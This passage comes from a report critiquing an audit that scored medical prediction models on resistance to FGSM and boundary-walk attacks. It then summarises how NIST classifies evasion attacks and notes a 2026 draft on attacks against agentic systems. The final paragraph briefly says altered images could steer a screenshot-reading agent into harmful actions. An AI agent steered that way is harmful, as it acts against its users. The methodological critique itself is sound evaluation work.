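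A perfect score is much harder to interpret. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient. The audit therefore trains a substitute logistic regression on 30% of the training data and uses its gradient, so the test on tree models is a transfer attack. The XGBoost models may resist the attack, or the substitute's gradient may have been little better than noise for them. Eniolade acknowledges that the audit cannot separate these explanations. Even with an accurate gradient, a single-step attack would be a weak test.

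The verdict depends on which explanation is right. If a better attack lowered the cancer XGBoost model's AUROC by 0.3, the model's total score would fall from 90.41 to 79.91, just below the threshold for "production". Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size and running a gradient-free search would help show whether the original score is justified.

The boundary test does not fill this gap. It gave the logistic regression on the cancer data a score of 0.974 out of 1, although FGSM had reversed that model's ranking. The test's walk takes at most 100 steps of 0.05, a total distance of 5, but the area of cell nuclei, one of the features in the data, can differ by hundreds between patients. The walk probably ended long before it reached the boundary.

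The FGSM scores for the two diseases are not comparable either, because the budget was 0.15 in original units for the cancer data and 0.05 in standardised units for the intensive care data. The audit also does not limit which features FGSM can change. The intensive care data includes age and sex. FGSM shifts sex by 0.05 standard deviations, just as it shifts heart rate, and this gives sex a value that no patient can have.

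The agents' perfect marks do not validate the audit. An agent got full marks if its total was within 5 points of the reference solution's and each component was within 0.10, so it could get them by reproducing a weak attack. The study is evidence that agents can follow a detailed specification. Eniolade notes that the scoring system still needs independent validation.

### Where official guidance places the attacks

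The 2025 NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack as white-box evasion attacks, which change a trained model's inputs to make it answer wrongly. The list does not include JSMA. NIST observes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values are continuous, whereas adversarial examples in cybersecurity must follow the rules of the application.

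NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, with public comments open until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as make predictions, and adds a separate index for those attacks. Vassilev and colleagues still list evasion among its keywords, alongside data poisoning and privacy breaches. Image attacks remain relevant because an agent that reads screenshots relies on an image encoder. For such an agent, an evaluator would also need to record whether the altered image led to a harmful action, which accuracy on labelled images does not measure.
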